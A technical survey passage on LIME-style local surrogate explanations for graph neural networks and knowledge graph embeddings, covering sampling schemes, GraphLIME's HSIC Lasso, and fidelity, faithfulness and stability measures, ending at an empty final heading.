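# Local surrogate explanations for graph and embedding models, and whether people can read them

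## Background: LIME, graph neural networks and knowledge graph embeddings

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates an opaque model around one prediction. People read the simple model instead of the opaque one. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and a short weighted sum reproduces the model's outputs for similar applicants, the weights serve as the reasons for the rejection. Fitting the surrogate requires only the opaque model's outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or any other model that returns a number. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known procedure, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and tested it on text and images.

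Citation networks, social networks and databases of linked facts are graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A model that predicts something about one node usually also uses the nodes around it, and many such models first turn every node into a vector of unnamed numbers learned in training. These properties cause problems for LIME, because it is not obvious what counts as a slightly altered copy of a case, and the quantities the model computes with may mean nothing to a reader.

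### How LIME works

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.80 of being positive, and the review contains the words "superb" and "dull". LIME makes several thousand copies of the review, deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each copy. Copies that lack "superb" might score around 0.30, and copies that lack "dull" around 0.90. LIME then fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation is the model's coefficients, one per word, which here come out near +0.5 for "superb" and −0.1 for "dull".

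Ribeiro and colleagues write the general procedure as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case to explain and f is the opaque model, so f(x) is the probability of the class in question. G is a family of simple models, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is one of them. The function π_x measures how close another case is to x. The loss L(f, g, π_x) grows as g's outputs depart from f's in the region defined by π_x. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. The selected model, ξ(x), is the one a person reads.

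For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and σ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. The complexity term is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is intractable, so LIME works in two stages. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero, picks K features. Ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients. With 5,000 samples, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

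The loss compares f(z) with g(z′), and the two models take different kinds of input. The opaque model takes x, which can be any list of numbers. The surrogate takes x′, the interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros that record which recognisable pieces of the case are present. In a text classifier, x may be an average of word vectors, a few hundred numbers with no labels, while x′ records which words are present. LIME switches some of the ones in x′ to zero, rebuilds the shortened text, averages its word vectors and runs f on the result. The explanation is therefore in terms of words, even though no single input to the classifier stands for a word. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a random forest that took averaged word vectors as input.

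LIME needs a way to convert the readable version, x′, back into the model's own input. This is easy for text, where a word can be deleted and the text encoded again. The choice of x′ also limits what the surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of present and absent image patches can explain this model, because the tone is in every patch. They also warn that if the opaque model is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no linear surrogate that approximates it well there.

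### Three choices

LIME is one method of surrogate explanation, though people often speak of it as the whole idea. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) object to this in *bLIMEy* and split LIME into interchangeable modules. A designer then chooses how to sample nearby cases, which surrogate to fit, and which features to fit it on.

It must be possible to convert the interpretable features x′ back to the original input x. Sokol and colleagues ask for a one-to-one mapping between the two, and show how LIME breaks this rule on tabular data. LIME sorts a numerical column into bins, and a bin such as "age 30 to 40" does not specify an exact age, so LIME draws one at random before it runs the model. This draw causes some of the variation between repeated runs of LIME on the same case.

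Sampling can also produce impossible cases. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical columns of a census dataset, a common way of making nearby cases, and counted how many of the resulting people were impossible, with a negative capital gain or negative working hours. The share was 72.86% when the noise treated the columns as independent and 73.20% when it preserved the correlations between them. A surrogate fitted to such a sample describes the opaque model mostly on inputs that cannot occur. These percentages do not generalise to other data, because two of the columns, capital gain and capital loss, are zero for most people and so become negative unusually easily, but they do show that preserving correlations does not prevent impossible values.

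Sokol and colleagues match the surrogate model to the user's question. A linear model shows how much each feature counts, provided the features share a scale and are reasonably independent. A small decision tree gives logical conditions of the form "class A when this holds and that does not".

Researchers have varied all three choices. In their survey *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) listed 48 techniques based on LIME and found no public code for half of what they reviewed. Most of the 48 deal with tables, images or time series. The survey lists only one technique for graphs, GraphLIME, which selects node features with a nonlinear surrogate. This count understates the work on graphs, because the survey includes only papers that explicitly address LIME's limitations or improve on it. Unlike *bLIMEy*, the survey also treats presenting the explanation to the user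 as a separate step.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from a node's features combined with those of its neighbours. A common example dataset is Cora, a citation network that Kipf and Welling (2016) used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its nodes are 2,708 research papers, and its edges are the 5,429 citation links between them. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and belongs to one of seven classes. Kipf and Welling trained their network on the labels of 20 papers per class and had it predict the classes of others.

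The network works in layers. Each layer takes the vector of every paper, adds in the vectors of the papers linked to it, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. In symbols:

H^(l+1) = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H^(l) W^(l) )

H^(l) has one row per paper, and H^(0) is the original table of words. Ã is the table of links, with an extra link from every paper to itself so that its own features count too. D̃ holds each paper's number of links, including the one to itself. W^(l) is the matrix of learned weights, and σ is the nonlinear function, not the kernel width in LIME. Paper j contributes to paper i with the weight 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are their link counts from D̃. If a paper has three citation links, one of them to a neighbor that has 99 such links, its own vector has weight 1/4 and that neighbor's has weight 1/√(4 × 100), or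 0.05. The last layer turns each row into seven probabilities, one per class.

One layer mixes in a node's immediate neighbours, and a second mixes in their neighbours, so the prediction for a paper depends on everything within two steps. A node's N-hop neighbourhood is the set of nodes reachable from it in at most N steps, and a network with N layers uses exactly that set. Kipf and Welling used two layers in their main experiments.

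A paper's predicted class may thus depend heavily on a word that appears only in the works it cites. An explanation might point to the paper's own words, its neighbours' words or particular citations, and a sampler could alter any of these. Cora is an easy case in one respect, because its features are words. A reader can already understand the model's input x, so a surrogate can use it directly.

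### Knowledge graphs and their embeddings

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A small family might give four:

- (Anna, mother of, Ben)
- (Ben, father of, Clara)
- (Ben, father of, David)
- (Clara, sibling of, David)

The people are nodes and each triple is a labelled arrow. Knowledge graphs are "notoriously incomplete" (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024, *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*), and this one lacks the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps by ranking the candidates for the empty place in a triple such as (Anna, grandmother of, ?). A person would find Clara by following two arrows, from Anna to Ben and from Ben to Clara.

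A knowledge graph embedding gives every entity and relation a learned vector. A scoring function turns the three vectors h, r and t of a triple into one number that measures how plausible the triple is. The coordinates of these vectors are called latent dimensions. Three scoring functions recur in the work on explanation.

TransE, from 2013, treats a relation as a step through space. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, score a triple by the distance

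d(h + r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

and a small distance means a plausible fact. If Ben sits at (1, 2) and "father of" is the step (0, −1), then Clara should sit near (1, 1). Their motive was that hierarchies are common in knowledge graphs, and in a drawing of a family tree the way from parent to child is always a step down the page. The survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) puts a minus sign in front of the distance, so that a higher score is better, as in the other models. The geometry has costs. David has the same father as Clara, so the formula pushes both towards the same point. And because Clara is David's sibling and David is Clara's, the step for "sibling of" has to shrink to almost nothing.

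Training pairs each true triple with a corrupted one, in which a random entity replaces the head or the tail, and adjusts the vectors until the true triple scores better by a margin. To test the model, Bordes and colleagues removed one entity from a triple not used in training, tried every entity in its place, and recorded the rank of the correct one. On FB15k, an extract of the Freebase knowledge graph with 14,951 entities, TransE ranked the correct entity in the top ten 47.1% of the time. This figure excludes other answers already known to be true from the ranking. For example, if Clara is the removed entity and David is also known to be Ben's child, placing David above Clara does not lower the result.

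DistMult replaces addition with multiplication. The score, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, is

Σ_i h_i r_i t_i

and a high value means a plausible fact. Each coordinate of r sets how much agreement between h and t on that coordinate counts. In a rerun of both models on FB15k, Yang and colleagues got 57.7% of right answers into the top ten with DistMult and 53.9% with TransE. The gap was far wider where one head has many tails, as with a father and his children: when the models had to find the tail there, DistMult scored 46.7% and TransE 17.4% on the more frequent relations, which fits the crowding in TransE's geometry. DistMult has a plain defect of its own. The order of a multiplication makes no difference, so (Ben, father of, Clara) and (Clara, father of, Ben) always get the same score.

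ComplEx repairs this with complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, define the score as

Re( Σ_i h_i r_i t̄_i )

where Re keeps the real part and the bar over t flips the sign of its imaginary part. One coordinate is enough to see the effect. Let Ben be 1, Clara be i and "father of" be i. Then (Ben, father of, Clara) scores Re(1 · i · (−i)) = 1, while the reversed triple scores Re(i · i · 1) = −1. A relation vector that is purely real gives a symmetric relation, and a purely imaginary one gives a relation that holds in one direction only. Trouillon and colleagues checked this on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one relation of each type. DistMult predicted only the symmetric one correctly.

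DistMult and ComplEx compute a score by summing over coordinates, and so does TransE when its distance is a sum of absolute differences. Each score therefore splits exactly into contributions from individual coordinates, and we can report, for instance, that coordinate 17 supplied most of it. This is a feature-fragment explanation, and because coordinate 17 has no name, readers learn nothing from it about Anna or Clara. They can read the triples, but the model uses those only during training. LIME can delete a word from a text and run the model again, whereas deleting (Anna, mother of, Ben) from the graph changes no score until someone retrains the vectors.

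### Fidelity and faithfulness

Two standards apply to all these explanations. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the opaque model's outputs on nearby cases. Faithfulness is how well the explanation identifies what the model relied on. Researchers mix up the two terms, and Ribeiro and colleagues use them interchangeably.

Burger gives fidelity a precise form for models that output probabilities, as the average squared disagreement

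D_μ(g, f) = E[ (g(X) − f(X))² ], with X drawn from μ

where μ is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the comparison takes place. A fidelity figure means little without μ. In one experiment Burger trained a small neural network on two-dimensional points, chose 50 places where it was almost undecided between two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to its outputs around each. The disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the case under explanation, about twice as much in the one region the explanation was supposed to describe. The set-up favours such a gap: the samples spread widely, so that only about 4% of them fall within the inner radius of 0.3, and LIME's distance weights exist to counter precisely this. Still, an average over a broad neighbourhood can hide a poor fit at its centre.

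A surrogate can also match the outputs well and give the wrong reasons. If a sampler always switches two features on and off together and the model uses only the first, a surrogate that puts all its weight on the second will still match every output in the sample. Burger found a milder version of this problem in the census data, where changes to the sampling altered the surrogates' coefficients without a comparable change in fidelity, so readers could not use the fidelity score to decide which coefficients to believe. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a related gap in regression tasks. Linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The network's advantage came from the small differences between its outputs and the surrogates' outputs.

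Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of what the model relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing LIME on models that people can read directly, namely sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any case. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text models, but only weak evidence that it is faithful to a GNN.

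Researchers usually test explanations of opaque models by removing features. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two such tests, one that erases the features the explanation ranks highest to check that the prediction changes, and another that keeps only those features to check that it stays the same. GNN researchers call these two measures of faithfulness Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the explanation's nodes or edges are removed, and Fidelity− is the drop when only they remain. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines the two requirements into one degree of faithfulness by taking their harmonic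 mean, so an explanation that fails either test completely scores zero.

Removal tests have a known problem, which the 2026 paper acknowledges for its own scores: a graph with parts removed may be unlike any in the network's training data. The prediction may then change sharply because the input is unusual, whether or not the removed parts mattered. These scores are best used to compare explainers under the same removal procedure, and are poor absolute measures of quality.

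Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They imagine a system that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system even though all its explanations would be false.

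## Sampling nearby cases in a graph or an embedding space

To explain how a GNN classified a paper in a citation network, LIME would delete words from that paper at random and run the GNN on each altered copy. The GNN also uses the words of linked papers, but these stay the same in every run, so the surrogate can't measure their effect.

The error can be large. Suppose a paper and the three papers linked to it all contain the word "neural", and Kipf and Welling's formula gives each of the four a weight of 1/4. Deleting the word from the first paper alone removes only a quarter of the word's contribution to that paper's first-layer vector. LIME may then give the word a small coefficient even if it decided the class.

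Researchers have tried several other ways to make nearby cases:

| Scheme | What varies | Query to the model | What counts as near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours | Nothing; the samples are other nodes | None beyond its existing predictions | Within N steps along edges |
| Masks | Which nodes, edges or features are switched on | A prediction on the altered graph | Few parts switched off, or no measure of closeness |
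| Noise on vectors | The coordinates of an entity's vector | A score for the altered vector | A short distance in the embedding space |
| Nearest triples | Nothing; the samples are known facts | A score for each fact | A short distance between embedded triples |

### Real neighbours

GraphLIME fits its surrogate to the nodes in the target's N-hop neighbourhood, using their real features and the GNN's existing predictions for them. Because it creates no artificial cases, it cannot produce impossible inputs like the people in Burger's census samples.

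The drawback is that the graph determines how large and varied the sample is. The average paper in Cora has only about four neighbours, a tiny sample for choosing among 1,433 words. Increasing N adds nodes that are less and less like the target. Neighbours may also be too alike. If all or none of them contain "neural", no surrogate can estimate the word's effect from them.

This evidence is also only correlational. A neighbour that contains "neural" differs from one that doesn't in many other ways, including the papers it cites. The sample shows which words are associated with a class near the target, but not whether removing a word would change the target's own prediction.

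### Switching parts of the graph off

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) samples nearby cases by changing node features and running the GNN again. For each sample, it picks nodes at random and resets their features to the average over all nodes, leaving every edge in place. It then records, for every node near the target, whether it reset the node's features and whether the node's own prediction changed significantly. It repeats this 400 to 4,000 times, depending on the dataset. Statistical tests then discard the nodes that show no dependence on the target, and the remaining nodes go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with conditional probabilities attached.

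PGM-Explainer can show that one neighbour matters only in combination with another, which a weighted sum cannot do. Vu and Thai tested it on a dataset they built so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. PGM-Explainer found the right nodes with an accuracy of 0.953. SHAP, which explains a prediction as a sum of separate contributions, reached 0.741, and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over edges, reached 0.612.

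Vu and Thai's evidence from real data is weaker. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of traders who rate each other, 87.3% of the top three accounts in PGM-Explainer's explanations were acceptable, against 53.7% for SHAP. But an account counted as acceptable if it had given the target a non-negative rating, and they say they do not know which neighbours the GNN used. They also measured what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, by asking ten people to score explanations from 0 to 10 for 48 graphs of handwritten digits, and PGM-Explainer scored highest.

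Average features are an odd replacement for real ones. In Cora each word is either present or absent, so an "average" paper, which contains a small fraction of every word in the vocabulary, is unlike any real paper.

Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, cut nodes out instead. Each of their samples is a list of ones and zeros that covers the target's own features and the nodes around it. A zero resets a feature to the dataset average, or removes all of a node's edges. If this would disconnect a distant node that is still switched on, the method restores one shortest path to the target and gives the nodes along it average features. A weighted linear regression then produces one coefficient per feature and per node. The weight of a sample z is

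π(z) = (M − 1) / ( M · |z| · C(M − 1, |z|) )

where M is the total number of features and nodes, |z| is how many of them the sample keeps, and C(M − 1, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| items from M − 1. With ten elements in total, a sample that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, one that keeps five has about 0.0014, and one that keeps a single element has 0.1 again. A nearly empty graph therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one. LIME's weights favour closeness to the original, whereas these favour samples in which the effect of one element is easy to isolate. They make the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players.

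The approximation assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear, but a GNN is not linear. To save computation, Duval and Malliaros also sample features and nodes separately. With ten of each, this reduces the possible samples from about a million (2^20) to about two thousand (2^10 + 2^10). However, the samples that vary the features then contain no neighbours. In a citation graph, GraphSVX therefore measures the effect of a paper's words with the paper's citations removed. This isolates the node, which is the same problem that made LIME unsuitable.

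In their main test on real data, Duval and Malliaros added 20% artificial features to Cora and to PubMed, a larger citation network, retrained the GNNs and explained 50 test papers. GraphSVX almost never ranked an artificial feature among the most important, and generally did so less often than LIME, SHAP and GraphLIME. It therefore avoids one kind of bad answer, but the test doesn't show whether the words it picks are the right ones.

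### When the mask itself changes the prediction

Masks, like removal tests, can produce graphs unlike those the GNN was trained on. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that removing part of a molecule, where nodes are atoms and edges are bonds, can leave a fragment that breaks the rules of valency. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared whole graphs with the known correct explanations inside them and with what remained after those explanations were removed, and found that both parts differed clearly from the original graphs. Removing only a tenth of the explanation kept the graphs within the normal range, which is a reason to prefer small changes.

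Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, traced part of the problem to how masks work. GNNs pass vectors called messages along edges, and a typical mask multiplies each message by a number ρ between 0 and 1. This removes information but also shrinks the message. Suppose one edge carries 20% of the total squared length of the messages in a layer, and the mask sets ρ to 0.5. The total falls by (1 − 0.5²) × 0.2, or 15%. If the same happens in three layers, the reductions compound to about 39%. Luo and colleagues found that the network's internal representation of a graph shifted even when the mask matched the correct explanation exactly. A change in the prediction may therefore come partly from smaller messages rather than from the loss of a particular edge.

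Their remedy mixes each message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

On average this preserves the squared length. But a message that points in a random direction is also unlike anything from training, so the remedy corrects only the size of the messages, not their content. Across eight graph classification benchmarks, the full method beat the best earlier one by 8.67% on recall, the share of the correct edges it found.

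Another approach changes the GNN's input. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) builds substitute graphs that contain the explanation and resemble the training data. Other methods train a second network on graphs with randomly dropped edges and use it to evaluate the masked graphs. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) adapts this idea to knowledge graphs by dropping distant edges more often than near ones, because the relevant facts usually lie close to the entities in the query. A second network handles incomplete graphs better, but the explanation then depends partly on a model other than the one being explained.

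### Noise and nearest facts in an embedding space

None of these masks works on a knowledge graph embedding, because its scoring function takes only vectors. KELIX and LinkLogic, two methods for explaining link prediction, add random noise to the vectors instead. This is easy and needs no retraining, since the scoring function accepts any vector.

Sampling by adding noise to an embedding assumes that a small move in the space is a small change in meaning. In the family example, Ben sits at (1, 2). The point (1.1, 1.9) is close to Ben, but it does not represent any person, and we cannot say how this altered Ben differs from the original. Small changes to many coordinates also add up. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 200 coordinates moves a vector by about 1.4 (0.1 × √200), which may be further than the distance to the nearest real entity.

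KGEPrisma samples the nearest known triples, which avoids the problem of nonexistent entities. This approach assumes that triples close together in the embedding space are similar in the ways that matter for the prediction. A nearest-neighbour search also returns the same number of triples however far away they are, so in a sparse region the samples may have little to do with the target.

Using a fixed set of nearest cases also removes the randomness that makes LIME's explanations differ from run to run. DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME for tables, groups the training data into clusters and takes its samples from those clusters. *DLIME-Graphs* (López, Diez and colleagues, 2022) extends this to triples. It turns each triple into a vector with SBERT, a model that encodes sentences, compresses the vectors with UMAP, and clusters them. It explains a test triple with a logistic regression,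 a decision tree and a list of the most similar triples.

López and colleagues report that the method produced an explanation for 100% of the test triples, but this figure does not measure whether the explanations were stable or correct. UMAP also involves random steps, so the procedure is deterministic only if UMAP's random seed is fixed. Because SBERT encodes text, "near" here means similar in wording or meaning, which may not match what the link prediction model treats as similar.

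### How stable the explanations are

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) distinguishes two forms of stability, consistency and robustness. Consistency means getting the same explanation each time for the same input. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly but the predicted class stays the same. The paper measures both by overlap, the number of elements two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Deterministic sampling guarantees consistency but not robustness.

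The main study of robustness that includes GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer is still an early one. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, tested seven explanation methods and two random baselines on nine datasets, mostly with a type of GNN called GraphSAGE. They altered each test node by adding noise to about a tenth of its features and occasionally rewiring its edges, and then explained it again. Instability is the normalised distance between the two explanations, so lower is better. These are the results for six of the datasets:

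| Method | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.052 | 0.440 | 0.374 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.183 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.270 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.192 | 0.376 |
| Random features | 0.386 | 0.403 | 0.426 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.375 |
| Random edges | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.378 |

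Scores near 0.375 are what chance would produce, because each explanation kept the top 25% of features or edges, and two unrelated random choices of a quarter disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the elements. GNNExplainer was therefore about as unstable as chance on most of these datasets. GraphLIME was very stable on Cora, but on PubMed, also a citation network, it was more than twice as unstable as random features. Agarwal and colleagues fairly conclude that surrogate methods are the most stable on average, but the average doesn't show how much GraphLIME's stability depends on the data.

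Stability alone is also a poor goal, since a method that always gave the same explanation would get a perfect score of zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured unfaithfulness, the change in the prediction when only the selected features or edges remain. In their table, random edges did best on only one of six datasets, Recidivism, where they scored 0.040 and GNNExplainer scored 0.042, although the text says they did best on most datasets. The differences between random edges and the explainers are still small, which reflects poorly on the explainers.

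The study also derives upper limits on instability. For an explanation made of the model's gradients, the limit is simple:

‖E′ − E‖ ≤ γ ‖x′ − x‖

The explanation E can change by at most γ times the change in the features x, and γ grows with the size of the GNN's weights. GraphLIME's limit is a constant multiplied by a noise term. The constant involves the inverse of a matrix K of how similar the sampled nodes are on a given feature. If two nodes have almost the same value, the inverse becomes huge, and if their values are identical, it does not exist. Neighbours that are too alike are therefore a problem here too, and the limit cannot cover data like Cora, where any two papers that lack a word have the same value for it.

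On the German credit dataset, no measured value exceeded its limit. But the proof for GraphLIME assumes very little noise, while the experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the difference between a word being present and being absent.

Later work has not updated these figures for GraphLIME. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured the stability of eight explainers on ten tasks, but excluded GraphLIME under selection criteria that included an open-source licence. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that GNNs trained from different random starting points vary substantially in robustness, so it retrained both the GNN and the explainer ten times. The margins of error in Agarwal and colleagues' study reflect differences between test nodes and would not include this variation between training runs.

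### Removing facts from a language model's knowledge graph

In GraphRAG, a language model looks up facts in a knowledge graph before it answers a question, so removing a triple from the graph can immediately affect the answer. In *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) remove triples to find out which facts shaped an answer.

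In one study, researchers built a graph of medical facts about diabetes, removed triples at random to make 20 altered versions, and had the system answer the same question with each. They measured how similar each answer was to the original answer, then fitted a linear surrogate using either weighted linear regression or a Bayesian variant. The surrogate's coefficients show how much each part of the graph mattered, and readers see them as colours on the graph. Because the features are readable facts, the method avoids the problem of unnamed coordinates.

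The published formula for KG-SMILE, however, puts cosine similarity where LIME's weighting has distance, so the graphs most like the original get the least weight, which is the reverse of what a local surrogate needs. The linear regression reached an R² of 1.00, with squared errors of about 10⁻³⁰ or less, which is rounding error. But a linear model with an intercept and 19 independent coefficients can fit any 20 values exactly, so a perfect fit to 20 samples is no evidence of fidelity. The paper reports no test on further samples.

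The test against expected answers is more informative. For ten questions, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues marked which nodes the explanation should highlight and computed the AUC, the probability that a marked node ranks above an unmarked one. The AUC averaged 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1, where temperature controls how random the language model's output is. Even at temperature 0, two questions about neonatal diabetes scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

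The paper measures faithfulness by correlating these AUC scores with the language model's accuracy on outside benchmarks, which does not test whether the model relied on the highlighted facts. The text reports correlations of 0.933 at temperature 0 and 0.070 at temperature 1, but a table reports 0.976 and 0.846.

To test stability, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues added one triple to the graph in each of ten trials and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations. At temperature 0, nine explanations stayed the same and one changed almost completely, with an overlap of 0.10. At temperature 1, the overlaps ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. They conclude that the lower temperature is more stable, but the average overlap is 0.91 at both temperatures.

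## GraphLIME: selecting node features with a nonlinear surrogate

GraphLIME explains how a GNN classified one node by listing the features that best track the GNN's predictions across the node's neighbourhood. For a paper in Cora, the explanation is a short list of words. In *GraphLIME*, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) argued that LIME does badly on GNNs because it ignores the graph and because its linear surrogate cannot follow a model that is highly nonlinear even near the node being explained. They therefore changed both the sampling and the surrogate. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2023) published a five-page journal version.

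### From neighbours to a list of words

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the target node and every node within N steps of it. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used two steps.
2. Run the GNN on the unaltered graph and record its output for each of these nodes.
3. For each feature, build a matrix of how similar every pair of nodes is on that feature.
4. Build one more matrix, of how similar every pair of nodes is in the GNN's output.
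5. Find non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of the feature matrices as close as possible to the output matrix, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Return the K features with the largest weights.

Some surveys wrongly describe GraphLIME as a method that perturbs the graph.

For feature k, the similarity of nodes i and j is

K_ij = exp( −(x_i − x_j)² / 2σ_x² )

where x_i and x_j are the two nodes' values on that feature and σ_x is a width that the user sets. With a width of 1, equal values have a similarity of 1, values one unit apart have 0.61, and values two units apart have 0.14. The output matrix L has the same form, with the GNN's outputs in place of the feature values.

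GraphLIME then centres each matrix, by subtracting its row and column averages, and divides it by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) explains the division: without it, a higher score for one feature than for another may not mean a stronger association with the output. With K̄_k and L̄ for the resulting matrices, step 5 is

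minimise ½ ‖ L̄ − Σ_k β_k K̄_k ‖² + ρ Σ_k β_k, with every β_k ≥ 0

GraphLIME selects features with HSIC Lasso. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method and tested it on images and gene measurements with thousands of features but only 100 to 210 samples. It is an ordinary lasso whose data points are pairs of nodes. A neighbourhood of 30 nodes gives 900 pairs, though the information still comes from only 30 nodes.

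### Relevance and redundancy

Multiplying out the square shows what the method rewards. The quantity to minimise becomes

½ − Σ_k β_k N(f_k, y) + ½ Σ_k Σ_m β_k β_m N(f_k, f_m) + ρ Σ_k β_k

N, the normalised HSIC of two variables, is the sum of the products of matching entries in their two matrices and runs from 0 to 1. The first sum rewards features that depend strongly on the output y. The double sum penalises pairs of selected features that depend on each other.

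Suppose that in some neighbourhood "neural" scores 0.6 against the GNN's output, "network" scores 0.5 and "Bayesian" scores 0.2. The first two words usually occur together, so their score against each other is 0.9, and "Bayesian" is unrelated to both. With ρ = 0.05, "neural" gets a weight of 0.55, which is its score minus the penalty. The solver adds features one at a time, and ranks each remaining feature by its relevance minus its overlap with those already chosen:

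N(f_k, y) − Σ_i β_i N(f_k, f_i)

For "network" this is 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.9, or 0.005, which is below the penalty, so its weight is zero. "Bayesian" keeps its full 0.2 and gets a weight of 0.15. The explanation is "neural, Bayesian". This is a good summary of what distinguishes the papers, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the GNN ignores "network".

### Curved effects and pure interactions

HSIC can detect relationships that correlation misses. Let a feature x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the output be y = x², which gives 1, 0 and 1. The covariance of x and y is exactly zero, so a linear model would give x no weight. With kernel widths of 1, the centred similarity matrices are:

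| | Feature: −1 | Feature: 0 | Feature: 1 | Output: −1 | Output: 0 | Output: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.47 | −0.08 | −0.39 | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.09 |

The products of matching entries add up to 0.124. The sizes of the two matrices are 0.896 and 0.525, so the normalised HSIC is 0.124 / (0.896 × 0.525), or about 0.26. With ρ = 0.05, HSIC Lasso would select x with a weight of about 0.21.

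Suppose y is the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary features, x₁ and x₂, so that y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the four possible cases are equally likely. Whether x₁ is 0 or 1, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true for x₂. Both features therefore score exactly 0, and HSIC Lasso selects neither, although together they determine y. A similarity matrix computed on both features at once would score about 0.17, but HSIC Lasso only builds matrices for single features.

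The method can still find features that interact, as long as each one also affects the output's distribution by itself. Yamada and colleagues generated data from

Y = X₁ exp(2X₂) + X₃² + noise

and hid the three relevant features among 1,000. X₁ averages zero, so X₂ has no effect on the average of Y, but it does affect how widely Y varies. HSIC Lasso selected good features here. A rival method that assumes separate additive effects did well on an additive dataset and poorly on this one.

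These scores are exact for whole distributions, but GraphLIME uses a sample of nodes, in which unrelated features also score above zero. If we shuffle a binary word feature at random among n nodes, its average score is at least 1/(n − 1). A one-step neighbourhood in Cora has about five papers, which makes this minimum 0.25, close to the score of the U-shaped relationship above. Using a two-step neighbourhood reduces this noise.

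### What the list leaves out

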